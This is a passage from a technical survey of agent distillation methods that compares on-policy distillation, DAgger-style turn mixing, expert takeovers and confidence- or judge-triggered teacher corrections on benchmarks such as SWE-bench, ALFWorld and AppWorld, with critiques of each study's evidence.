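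The rise could also come partly from successful rollouts ending early, which leaves mostly rollouts that are going badly in the averages for late turns. If those rollouts had high perplexity from the start, the average would rise even if perplexity didn't rise within any single rollout.

Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the cause in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* by aligning rollouts at their first error. They studied 456 customer-service tasks with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. Across all rollouts, the average log-probability that the teacher assigned to the student's text rose by only 0.07 over the first 13 turns, which corresponds to a fall of about 7% in perplexity.

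In 267 failed tasks, the teacher's log-probability, corrected for turn number, was steady until the first action that departed from the reference solution, dropped at that action and stayed lower afterwards. The difference was modest, at 0.30 standard deviations. These results suggest that the teacher's agreement falls because of particular wrong actions, and that rollout length matters mainly because longer rollouts give the student more chances to take one.

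Even a weak student can sometimes learn from its own rollouts. In the experiments of Li, Zheng and colleagues, OPD raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student's success rate from 0.2% to 19.3% on ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms. OPD doesn't need successful rollouts, because the teacher scores every token, including those in failed rollouts. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, the same student's success rate fell from 2.3% to 1.5%.

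Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* that OPD has a limitation even if the teacher's scores are perfect. The teacher can mark an action as bad, but the rollout still continues from that action, so the student never sees what would have followed a better one. If the expert takes the turn instead, the student sees what follows from the expert's action.

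### Alternating turns on coding tasks

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, by Li, Qiang and colleagues, tests two ways of mixing student and teacher turns. In the DAgger-style version, a random draw before each turn picks the teacher with probability $\beta$ and the student otherwise. In the AggreVaTe-style version, the student takes the first 0 to 40 turns and the teacher takes the rest, with the student's part getting longer as training goes on.

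In both versions, the student trains on the teacher's response at every turn, whether the student or the teacher acted, as in the original DAgger. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

Training runs for five rounds of 512 tasks each. In the DAgger-style version, the teacher's share of turns is 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. The teacher therefore takes most of the turns throughout training, although the general description of the method has its share falling towards zero. The student must take every turn in use, but at a teacher's share of 60%, its chance of taking any given five turns in a row during training is $0.4^5$, or about 1%.

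The two students have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher is a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same Qwen3 family. Li, Qiang and colleagues tested them on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real bugs in software projects. The table shows the percentage solved. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and trains the model towards the better ones.

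| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on successful teacher rollouts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| OPD | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| AggreVaTe-style mixture | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The DAgger-style students solved 18 and 17 more tasks than the OPD students. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so neither difference is conclusive alone, but both favor the DAgger-style students. On 100 held-out training tasks, they led by one and three tasks. The AggreVaTe-style students beat OPD by only about five tasks at each size, too few to tell the methods apart. The weak GRPO result is little evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO trained on a different and much smaller set of 293 tasks.

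The differences were clearer early in training, as we would expect from the argument about weak students. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 20% of a 100-task subset with either mixture and 13% with OPD. With more data, the DAgger-style student reached 26%, while the SFT student peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

The students' divergence from the teacher followed the same pattern. On histories the student produced, reverse KL was already close to 0.10 for both mixtures after 3,000 samples, while OPD's was still near 0.126. Reverse KL then stayed flat for the mixtures but rose again for SFT. The mixtures thus kept the student close to the teacher on the student's own histories, even though the teacher had taken many of the turns in training.

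Li, Qiang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the failures of the 4-billion-parameter student. Before training, the student submitted a patch on 52% of tasks. SFT, OPD and both mixtures all raised this to between 97% and 99%, so submission rate doesn't distinguish the mixtures from SFT or OPD. Among submitted patches that failed, syntax and runtime errors made up 20.3% after SFT, 17.6% after OPD and 15.9% after DAgger-style training.

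The paper also reports that repetitive loops caused 44.3% of OPD's failures to submit, compared with 22.7% for the DAgger-style student. But OPD failed to submit on only about seven tasks and the DAgger-style student on about ten, so loops caused roughly three of these failures for OPD and two for the student. Most of the DAgger-style student's failures overall were complete patches that didn't fix the bug.

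### Handing over once

Lauffer and colleagues call their takeover method on-policy expert corrections. It trains the student only on the expert's part of successful rollouts. The program draws a switching point between 0 and 30 turns. At the switch, it rewrites the history in the expert's format, and nothing in the expert's prompt reveals that another model took the earlier turns.

Besides making it possible to test a finished patch, this method takes less compute than plain DAgger, according to Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. With one switch, the expert processes the history from scratch only once, rather than each time it is asked for an action.

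Both students had already trained on expert trajectories, 5,000 for the 7-billion-parameter student and 2,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The expert was a 32-billion-parameter open model for the smaller student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the larger one.

Compared with ordinary demonstrations, the corrections improved the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by a relative 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger. Training the larger student on 961 corrected rollouts and 961 demonstrations gave a success rate of 39.0%, while 2,000 demonstrations gave about 34.4%, a difference of 23 of the 500 tasks. The best model was trained on 961 corrected rollouts and 2,000 demonstrations and reached 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 demonstrations alone. A mixture of corrections and demonstrations worked better than either kind of data alone.

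Training each student on its own successful rollouts barely changed the smaller one and made the larger one much worse. Both had learned bad ways of solving some tasks. For example, a student might read the same files over and over, find the bug by chance and pass the tests. Because it passed, the whole rollout goes into the training set, and its dozens of nearly identical actions teach the student to keep rereading. Lauffer concludes that passing tests isn't enough to show that a rollout is good training data.

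When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger student on its own turns as well as the expert's, it scored 31.8%, compared with 40.0% when it trained on the expert's turns alone and 31.2% before this training. Including its own turns made no difference to the smaller student's score. They also filtered out rollouts with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Without this filter, the larger student's score dropped from 40.0% to 36.4%. The smaller student's score on SWE-bench Lite dropped from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before this training. The filter had removed only about 8% of the smaller student's rollouts and 4% of the larger one's.

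Later handovers seemed slightly better. Students scored 31.0% when the expert took over within the first 6 turns, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The gap between the earliest and latest groups is eight tasks, so it's weak evidence that the expert should wait.

The method has no equivalent of DAgger's no-regret guarantee, as Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge. The histories after the switch still come from the expert, as Hsieh and colleagues objected. The student's opening turns also go out of date as training changes the student. Discarding failed rollouts also leaves out the situations from which even the expert couldn't recover. Collecting new rollouts in several rounds would fix the outdated openings but not the other two problems.

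In OLIVE, a method by Wang and colleagues, the current student takes the first 5 or 10 turns, the teacher continues for up to 5 more, and the student trains on the teacher's turns. The updated student then starts the next rollout, so the opening turns reflect its latest behaviour. OLIVE keeps every rollout, whether or not the teacher solves the task, so the training data isn't skewed towards situations that are easy to recover from. However, it lacks the filter that Lauffer and colleagues use, which removes bad examples based on test results.

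### A different loss for each kind of turn

Li, Zheng and colleagues add expert turns to OPD and call the result Guided-OPD. As in the DAgger-style mixture, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student takes each turn, but in Guided-OPD the teacher eventually stops taking turns. Its probability of acting, $\beta$, starts at 1 and follows a cosine curve to 0 over the first 200 of 250 training steps. It is about 0.85 at step 50, 0.5 at step 100 and 0.15 at step 150. The last 50 steps are ordinary OPD.

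The training loss depends on who acted. With $z_t = 1$ for a teacher turn and $z_t = 0$ for a student turn, the loss for a rollout is

$$\sum_t \Big[(1-z_t)\,D(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + z_t\,D(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\Big],$$

where both divergences apply at the history before turn $t$. Student turns use reverse KL, which penalises moves the teacher wouldn't make, and teacher turns use forward KL, which penalises missing the moves it does make.

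Student turns and teacher turns serve different purposes. When the student acts, its choice determines how the rollout continues, and the most useful thing for it to learn is whether the teacher would accept that choice. The teacher's turns demonstrate actions that the student might never try and should learn to take.

Suppose the teacher runs the failing test 49.5% of the time and the student 1% of the time. In forward KL, that action contributes $0.495 \times \ln(0.495/0.01)$, or about 1.93, which strongly pushes the student to learn it. In reverse KL, it contributes $0.01 \times \ln(0.01/0.495)$, or about −0.04. Reverse KL weights each action by how often the student takes it, so the action that the teacher's turn was meant to demonstrate would have little effect on the loss.

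In a mixed rollout, whether the student or the teacher takes each turn is drawn independently of what came before, so student turns and teacher turns start from the same mixture of histories. The two losses differ in what the student learns at a history, and $\beta$ controls which histories it trains on. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe the losses as training on histories produced by the student and by the teacher respectively, which isn't quite right for a mixed rollout.

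They tested the pairing on a 1.7-billion-parameter student, averaging success rates over ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The standard pairing reached 19.9%. Using reverse KL on every turn gave 17.8%, using forward KL on every turn gave 17.0%, and swapping the two losses gave 15.5%. This order fits the argument, though the standard pairing beat reverse KL throughout by only about two points. In the same tests, every fixed value of $\beta$ did worse than the gradual withdrawal.

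Guided-OPD also lowered the teacher's perplexity at every turn, with the largest reductions late in the rollout. Its advantage over OPD appeared at all three student sizes:

| Student | Success, OPD | Success, Guided-OPD | Relative gain | Score, OPD | Score, Guided-OPD | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.3% | 15.0% | 32.8% | 25.2 | 34.0 | 35.3% |
| 1.7B | 16.1% | 19.9% | 23.7% | 32.3 | 37.9 | 17.6% |
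| 4B | 21.1% | 25.4% | 20.1% | 38.7 | 42.6 | 10.3% |

Li, Zheng and colleagues say that smaller students benefit more because they drift further from what the teacher knows. The scores, which give partial credit out of 100 and cover only ScienceWorld and WebShop, support this, with gains of 8.9, 5.7 and 4.0 points from the smallest student to the largest. The success rates don't, since they rose by 3.7, 3.8 and 4.2 points. The smallest student had the largest relative gain in success mainly because it started from a lower rate. Expert turns helped it get further into its tasks, but they didn't raise its success rate by more than they raised the other students'.

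The 4-billion-parameter student also passed its 30-billion-parameter teacher on the partial-credit score, 42.6 to 41.4. The teacher still completed more tasks, 27.7% to 25.4%.

### How the schemes compare

An expert who takes over can hand control back after each turn or keep it. Li, Qiang and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, since both versions use the same students, teacher and tasks. Alternating turns beat a single handover by 2.8 points for the smaller student and 2.5 for the larger. The two versions also differ in how many turns the teacher takes, so the cause of the improvement isn't certain.

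Li, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with AdaSwitch, an older method that passes the rest of a generation to the teacher once the two models diverge enough. AdaSwitch beat OPD only for the smallest student. They argue that the student never practises the later part of a generation, which it has to produce alone after training.

Wang and colleagues got a different result when they compared OLIVE with reruns of the other methods, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher on five text-based tasks. The comparison includes two variants of TCOD. The "F2B" variant has no expert turns and starts with very short rollouts, which get longer as training proceeds. The "B2F" variant relies on successful teacher trajectories collected beforehand. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

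| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | BabyAI | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 0.1 | 23.0 | 38.3 | 30.5 | 22.3 |
| OPD | 22.3 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 43.1 | 29.6 | 24.9 |
| TCOD (F2B) | 28.0 | 0.5 | 45.5 | 62.5 | 37.8 | 34.9 |
| TCOD (B2F) | 37.1 | 0.8 | 39.5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 36.3 |
| Guided-OPD | 27.1 | 0.8 | 45.5 | 67.8 | 37.5 | 35.7 |
| OLIVE | 40.0 | 7.5 | 55.3 | 67.5 | 39.1 | 41.9 |

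In this rerun, Guided-OPD again outperformed OPD, by almost 11 points on average. The results give less support to the idea that the improvement comes from the expert's turns. TCOD's F2B variant came within a point of Guided-OPD without any expert turns, by limiting how far the student could go wrong. In the original comparison by Li, Zheng and colleagues, Guided-OPD led that variant by 2.4 points in average success for a student of the same size.

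OLIVE's lead shows that a handover can work well, at least when the student's openings stay up to date. Its largest relative advantage was on ScienceWorld, where the case for expert turns is strongest because the untrained student almost never succeeded and training with OPD didn't help. But Wang and colleagues were comparing their own method with others', and OLIVE differs from Guided-OPD in its loss as well as its rollouts.

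All these experiments compare training methods on small open models, and none of the scores is the best on its benchmark. For example, Li, Qiang and colleagues report 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but they list another open coding agent, with 32 billion parameters, that scores 36.6%. In both their experiments and those of Li, Zheng and colleagues, the student models come from the same model family as their teachers. A student from another family might drift further from its teacher, which could make expert turns more useful or make the teacher's actions harder to copy.

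A random draw can also give the expert a turn that the student would have handled well. In *UOPD* (2026), a single teacher turn improved rollouts more at a step where the teacher's confidence was low than at a random step. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the choice partly random, but makes the expert more likely to act the more its policy and the student's disagree about the turn.

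## Stepping in only where the agent goes wrong

Choosing the expert's turns at random also leaves some serious mistakes uncorrected, so other researchers try to find the mistakes and correct only those. They argue that when the expert steps in matters more than how often.

The idea comes from robotics. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) had a person watch a car drive itself, take over when it got into danger and hand control back once it was safe. The car was trained only on the person's driving. In simulation it learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger, which switches control between the person and the car at random and can make the controls feel delayed to the person. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) replaces the person's judgement with a rule. The learner is a group of neural networks, and it may act only if its action is close to the expert's and the networks largely agree.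 Training a language-model agent takes thousands of rollouts, too many for a person to watch, so recent methods also automate the decision to step in.

### The effect of one well-timed correction

*UOPD* reports a controlled experiment on ALFWorld's household tasks. The student was an untrained 3-billion-parameter model, and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned the tasks through reinforcement learning. Neither was trained during the experiment, so any difference comes from the correction itself. The student attempted 100 tasks in familiar rooms, with a limit of 50 turns. The teacher then scored each of the student's responses by the average log-probability it gave to the tokens. A low score means the teacher would have been unlikely to write that response.

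The researchers set a threshold that a quarter of the responses fell below. It was about −1.216, equivalent to a probability of 30% per token. In each rollout they found the first turn below the threshold, leaving out the opening and final turns. They reset the environment, replayed the student's actions up to that turn, ran one action from the teacher instead of the student's, and let the student finish alone. For comparison, they also replaced one action at a random turn of the same rollout. They had matching replays for 93 tasks:

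| Condition | Tasks completed | Rollouts that returned to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 13 (14%) | 87 (94%) |
| Teacher acts on one random turn | 15 (16%) | 85 (91%) |
| Teacher acts on one low-confidence turn | 24 (26%) | 75 (81%) |

A rollout returns to an earlier state when the simulated household changes and later goes back to exactly how it was, which often means the agent is undoing its own work. After a low-confidence correction, the teacher gave higher probabilities to the student's own next few responses.

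Stepping in at the low-confidence turn led to success on nine more tasks than stepping in at a random turn. The difference is about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 if we treat the two results as independent, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

The comparison also confounds low confidence with timing. The low-confidence correction came at the first turn below the threshold, which would be around the fifth turn if low scores were scattered evenly. A random turn in a 50-turn rollout falls around the middle on average. Some of the advantage may therefore come from correcting early, which leaves the student more turns to benefit. The experiment didn't include an expert that always acted on the fifth turn, which might do nearly as well.

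In *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 1,000 failed rollouts from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. They replaced the student's action at the turn where student and teacher disagreed most. This improved the outcome in 30.9% of the rollouts, compared with 5.7% when they replaced the action at a random turn. The difference appeared in all three environments and is far too large to be due to chance. Intervening early could again explain part of the difference.

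They also found that well-chosen turns don't guarantee good corrections. WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit, so a correction can still lower a failed rollout's score. On those two benchmarks, 19.0% of the corrections at high-disagreement turns lowered the score.

### What a correction is worth

*UOPD* gives an exact formula for how much corrections improve a rollout. Let $J$ now stand for expected reward, so that higher is better. Let $\pi_S$ be the student alone and $\pi_G$ the student with the teacher's corrections. Then

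$$J(\pi_G)-J(\pi_S)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_G}\Big[\sum_t I_t\,\big(Q_t(h_t,a_t^T)-Q_t(h_t,a_t^S)\big)\Big].$$

Here $I_t$ is 1 if the teacher acts on turn $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, $a_t^S$ is the action the student proposed, and $a_t^T$ is the teacher's replacement. $Q_t(h,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ at history $h$ if the student then finishes the task alone. The value of each correction is the expected reward after the teacher's action minus the expected reward after the student's own action. The total improvement is the expected sum of these differences.

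The proof adds up how much each executed action raises or lowers the reward the student can expect from that point on. That expected reward is calculated with the student choosing the actions, so the student's own proposals average out to zero and only the replacements contribute to the total.

The formula doesn't guarantee that corrections help. For that, the paper assumes "average recoverability", meaning that the corrections are worth at least some positive amount $\gamma$ on average. Individual corrections may still do harm. If $N$ is the number of corrections in a rollout, then

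$$J(\pi_G)-J(\pi_S)\ \ge\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

If each correction raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points on average and the teacher makes three per rollout, the assisted student succeeds 15 points more often. In the ALFWorld experiment, the teacher made one correction per rollout, so the change in success rate directly estimates the average effect of a correction. Success rose by about 12 points when the correction came at a low-confidence turn and 2 points when it came at a random one.

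This makes the case for timing precise, since the benefit depends on the number of corrections and their average value, and a better detector raises that average. But the proof only assumes that low teacher confidence picks out turns where $\gamma$ is positive, and only experiments can establish that. The result also covers only the assisted rollout, not the student acting alone after training.

The formula also scores an action by what the *student* can do next. In Ross and Bagnell's cliff example, the expert's choice of the short road would therefore count as a harmful correction under this formula, but not under AggreVaTe's cost-to-go.

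### Four ways to find the mistake

In JudgeMix, the method of Hsieh and colleagues, a judge model checks the student's proposed action against the task and the history. The action runs only if the judge approves it; otherwise, the expert's action runs. The judge is the same model as the expert, given a strict list of criteria. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone apps by writing code, one criterion is that the agent must read a function's documentation before calling it.

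In one example, the student has to name the artist that a music app recommends most. The student tries to log in with an email address without looking up what the login function expects. The judge rejects this, and the function does require a username. The expert supplies two of the nine actions in the rollout, and the student does the rest, including counting the artists.

In UOPD, the teacher scores each proposed action before it runs, using the same score as the experiment above. If the score is low compared with recent ones, the teacher writes and executes its own action instead. The student trains with much the same pair of losses as in Guided-OPD.

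FTB-OPD, from Chen and colleagues, looks at what happens after the correction. It builds on the B2F variant of TCOD, in which the student takes over partway through a successful trajectory. Once the student has finished, the method works as follows:

1. Find the student's turn where its text is most over-confident by the teacher's standards, meaning that the student's average log-probability exceeds the teacher's by the most.
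2. Reset the environment, replay everything up to that turn, and run an action from the teacher.
3. Let the student continue for three turns, and compare these with three turns that follow its original action.
4. In each continuation, count the share of tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. Keep the correction only if this share is higher after the teacher's action.

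Only the teacher's action joins the training data. The continuations serve purely as a test.

In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wait until the student's attempt is over before correcting it. They argue that many actions can be judged only later, when a tool returns its result or the task fails. In their method, SCoRe, the teacher reads the complete trajectory alongside the correct answer, finds the first error and rewrites that step. The student then continues from there. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times. SCoRe keeps a trajectory for training only if the student eventually reaches the right answer.

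One of their examples is a geometry problem in which two sides of a triangle are equal. The student matches up the wrong pair of angles and gets 135° for an angle that should be 22.5°. The teacher corrects that one step, and the student works out the final answer of 45° itself.

The methods need different things:

| Method | When it decides | What it requires | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
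| JudgeMix | Before the action runs | A judge that can assess single steps | One judge call per turn |
| UOPD | Before the action runs | The teacher's token probabilities | Teacher scoring during the rollout |
| FTB-OPD | After the rollout | Token probabilities and a resettable environment | Replay and extra student turns |
| SCoRe | After the rollout | The correct answer and a way to resume midway | A review of each failed attempt |

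On-policy distillation (OPD) already has the teacher score every token, so UOPD adds little training time. UOPD took 11.5% longer to train than OPD on ALFWorld and 14.7% longer on WebShop. In the same comparison, its training time was 13.8% shorter than FTB-OPD's on ALFWorld and 36.5% shorter on WebShop. In Chen and colleagues' own ALFWorld runs, FTB-OPD took 41% longer per step than the curriculum it builds on for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and 15% longer for a 4-billion-parameter one. It was still faster than OPD because the curriculum shortens the student's rollouts.

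Lyu and colleagues report that when one correction was enough, the teacher read and wrote about 811 tokens per correction on mathematics tasks and 1,260 on search tasks. Their agents use a Python interpreter and a search engine, so resuming an attempt is easy. Neither SCoRe nor FTB-OPD would be practical on phones with live accounts, like those Ye and colleagues use.

### How much the judge helps

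Hsieh and colleagues trained students with 2 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, and the larger one also on AutomationBench, which consists of office tasks in business software. Each benchmark has a Test-Normal set of familiar kinds of task and a Test-Challenge set with apps that never appear in training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over eight runs:

| Training | AppWorld 2B, Normal | AppWorld 2B, Challenge | AppWorld 9B, Normal | AppWorld 9B, Challenge | AutomationBench 9B, Normal | AutomationBench 9B, Challenge |
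|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Expert demonstrations | 32.1 | 19.2 | 77.4 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Student rollouts, expert targets | 17.2 | 8.0 | 77.8 | 67.2 | 13.4 | 8.0 |
| Mid-rollout takeover | 34.8 | 18.1 | 77.9 | 67.9 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
| DAgger | 35.6 | 19.2 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| JudgeMix | 40.9 | 23.3 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 28.5 | 15.1 |

JudgeMix has the highest score in every column, but its lead varies widely. For the 2B student on Test-Normal, it beat DAgger by 5.3 points, or about nine of the 168 tasks. For the 9B student on the same tasks, it beat the takeover method by 0.8 points, little more than one task. On AutomationBench, it beat DAgger by 7.5 points on Test-Normal and by 0.1 on Test-Challenge.

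A weak student makes more mistakes for a judge to catch, which may explain the difference between the 2B and 9B students on AppWorld. It doesn't explain AutomationBench, where the same 9B student gained a lot on one set of tasks and nothing on the other.

It's hard to tell how much of JudgeMix's lead over DAgger comes from the timing of the expert's corrections. JudgeMix also gives less weight in training to turns the judge accepted. With equal weights, the 2B student scored 38.3, which cut its lead over DAgger's 35.6 by about half. JudgeMix also adds examples of recovering from rejected actions, and without these the 2B student scored 33.4, below DAgger. The DAgger version gave the expert half of the turns at random, in a single round of data collection, so the number of corrections wasn't matched either.

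The judge did improve the rollouts. With the 2B student, 78.5% of judged rollouts succeeded, compared with 51.2% of randomly mixed ones. But the result of 33.4 suggests that improving the rollouts isn't enough to improve the student.

The judge may be most useful for tasks with no automatic test of success. JudgeMix normally discards failed rollouts. When Hsieh and colleagues kept them all, the 2B student's score rose slightly to 42.6, while the 9B student's fell from 78.7 to 77.5.

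### Better evidence on timing

UOPD's comparison of signals more cleanly separates the effect of when the teacher acts from the effect of how much it acts. The random version changes only which turns the teacher takes, keeping the same scheduled rate, the same way of executing the teacher's actions, and the same training loss for the student. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter student, averaged over three evaluation runs. Success on WebShop here means a perfect match with the shopper's request.

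| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop score | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | 88.1 | 85.3 | 77.5 | 66.9 |
| TCOD (F2B) | 85.7 | 87.1 | 76.4 | 64.3 |
| TCOD (B2F) | 86.4 | 85.6 | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| FTB-OPD | 87.4 | 86.6 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Teacher acts on random turns | 88.3 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 64.6 |
| Teacher acts where the confidence gap is large | 89.8 | 87.8 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
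| Teacher acts where its confidence is low (UOPD) | 90.0 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 69.3 |

In unfamiliar rooms, intervening at low-confidence turns beat intervening at random ones by 5 percentage points, or about seven of 134 tasks. Choosing turns by the confidence gap, which is how much more probability the student assigns to the response than the teacher does, worked almost as well on success rates. But on WebShop's score, it did no better than choosing turns at random.

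Random corrections gave no overall benefit over plain OPD, whereas in Guided-OPD random teacher turns helped students of every size. The Guided-OPD students probably benefited because they completed only 11% to 21% of their tasks with OPD, so the teacher could help on almost any turn. A student that already completes 85% of its tasks seldom needs help on a random turn.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, UOPD scored 76.8 on WebShop, compared with 66.3 for OPD, and its success rate in unfamiliar rooms was 86.6%, compared with 84.8%. On four sets of questions that require several searches, it beat OPD by 2.7 to 8 points. Some of the other leads are very small, such as 69.3 against FTB-OPD's 69.0 on WebShop success. Repeating the evaluation doesn't measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

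Chen and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion about timing. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and averaged results over three seeds. On ALFWorld, the curriculum without corrections reached 68.6%. Adding corrections at random turns lowered this to 62.3%, even though the look-ahead test had filtered them. Corrections at the turn of greatest disagreement raised it to 71.9% without the test and 74.1% with it. Choosing the turn by disagreement rather than at random therefore added about 12 points. The test added only about 2, which is well within the variation between seeds.

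In the main comparison, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, FTB-OPD's average success rate was 16.6 points above OPD and 7.6 above the curriculum alone. Most of that 7.6-point gain came from WebShop, where success rose from 40.3% to 57.7%. On ScienceWorld it rose from 6.7% to 6.8%. In *UOPD*'s rerun with stronger teachers, FTB-OPD stayed within about 3 points of OPD on every success rate, so its large advantage over OPD may depend on OPD doing badly.

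SCoRe provides the least evidence about timing, because Lyu and colleagues didn't compare it with corrections at other turns. They tested a 7-billion-parameter student with a 72-billion-parameter teacher on eight sets of mathematics and factual questions. Copying complete demonstrations gave an average score of 43.0, and training on corrected attempts gave 46.1. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which starts each attempt just before the student's original error, raised the score to 52.3, above the teacher's 51.1. Correction alone therefore accounts for 3.1 of the 9.3 points gained.

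Lyu and colleagues also prove that SCoRe's errors grow linearly with the length of the task, whereas the bound for cloning is quadratic. But the proof assumes that the trained student errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the turns in its *own* rollouts, so the bound of $H\varepsilon$ errors on average over $H$ turns follows almost by definition. The theorem doesn't show whether training on corrected attempts achieves a small $\varepsilon$, which is the difficult question. Lyu and colleagues describe the result as conditional.

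### When the detector is wrong

A detector can miss a mistake or reject a good action. Suppose a judge catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly rejects 10% of good actions. In a 15-turn rollout with three mistakes, it makes 2.7 necessary corrections on average and 1.2 unnecessary ones. Once the student has improved to one mistake per rollout, the figures are 0.9 and 1.4, so most of the corrections are unnecessary. A judge that is good enough early in training can therefore make too many unnecessary corrections later, unless it becomes more accurate or steps in less often.

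Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable judge would harm both the rollouts and the training weights. Their evidence that the judge is reliable is indirect. When they trained the 9B student on its own successful AppWorld rollouts, removing the steps that the judge rejected raised its score from 52.4 to 59.2. The verdicts are clearly informative, but this result doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

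The paper's published examples are inconsistent. In the music task, the judge accepts a call that retrieves the user's passwords, although the student hasn't read that function's documentation. In another task, the paper lists making the same call without reading the documentation as one reason for rejecting an action, but the expert's replacement then makes that call. No judge checks the expert's actions, and since the judge and the expert are the same model, they may also miss the same errors.

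Teacher confidence has a different weakness. It measures how surprising a response is, not whether it is wrong. UOPD scores the student's reasoning along with its action, so clumsy reasoning that leads to a good action can still trigger a correction. Chen and colleagues' data suggest that corrections triggered by disagreement have a similar problem. On WebShop, 31% of the corrections that passed their look-ahead test didn't change the student's action. The environment would have responded the same way, so any improvement in the following turns came from the teacher's wording or chance.

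That test is noisy because it compares only one pair of continuations. Chen and colleagues prove that if a correction has no real benefit, the probability of seeing an improvement of at least $m$, averaged over $K$ pairs, is at most $e^{-Km^2/2}$. With one pair and an improvement of 10 percentage points, this limit is 99.5%, too high to be informative. Getting it below 5% would take about 600 pairs. The true error rate is probably much lower than the limit, but they still accept some noise and use one pair to save time.

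SCoRe tests whether the student finally gets the right answer, which is harder to pass by luck, but the teacher has that answer when it writes the correction. In one example, the question is which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned, and the expected answer is the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The student finds several awards won by members of the band Deep Purple and answers with one of them. The teacher replaces this answer with a search for "Deep Purple Rock and Roll Hall of Fame", although the search results listed for the earlier steps don't mention the Hall of Fame. The student then gives the expected answer, so the correction passes. Training on this example teaches the student to make a search that it had no reason to make.

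## Letting mistakes stand and correcting only the training target

The main argument against replacing an agent's actions during training is that nobody corrects the agent afterwards. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of its turns. It reaches turn 20 without a mistake only about 14% of the time ($0.9^{19}$). The more mistakes an expert detects and replaces in training, the less the training histories resemble those the agent will produce on its own. If the expert replaced every mistake, every training history at turn 20 would be free of mistakes, and the agent would have practised mainly for a situation it rarely meets.

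The expert can teach without acting in the rollout. DAgger needs the expert's labels, but it often worked best when the expert stopped choosing actions after the first round. On this view, the student's mistakes should stand, and the expert should only supply a better training target for each history.

### Scoring the student's own tokens

On-policy distillation (OPD) applies this idea one token at a time. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for language models, which borrows from DAgger. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. The students had 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On summarisation, translation and school mathematics, these students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as students trained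 on fixed text.

Thinking Machines uses a simpler procedure:

1. The student attempts the task, and the program records the log-probability of each token it writes.
2. The teacher reads the student's text in a single pass, and the program records the log-probability the teacher gives to the same tokens.
3. Each token's score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

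For a token $x_t$ that follows the text $h_t$, the score is

$$r_t=\log\pi^*(x_t\mid h_t)-\log\hat\pi(x_t\mid h_t).$$

Averaged over the tokens the student might write, $-r_t$ is the reverse KL at that point. In the calendar example, suppose the student's action is to open the wrong file, and treat each word as one token:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
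| open | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.69 |
| billing.py | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |

Training makes "open" somewhat more likely and "billing.py" much less likely. If the only other possible second token were "calendar.py", the reverse KL at the second token would be $0.5\ln(0.5/0.02)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.98)$, or 1.27. The score of a single sampled token is a noisy estimate of that average. The computer still opens billing.py, so the teacher scores everything that follows with the wrong file in the history.

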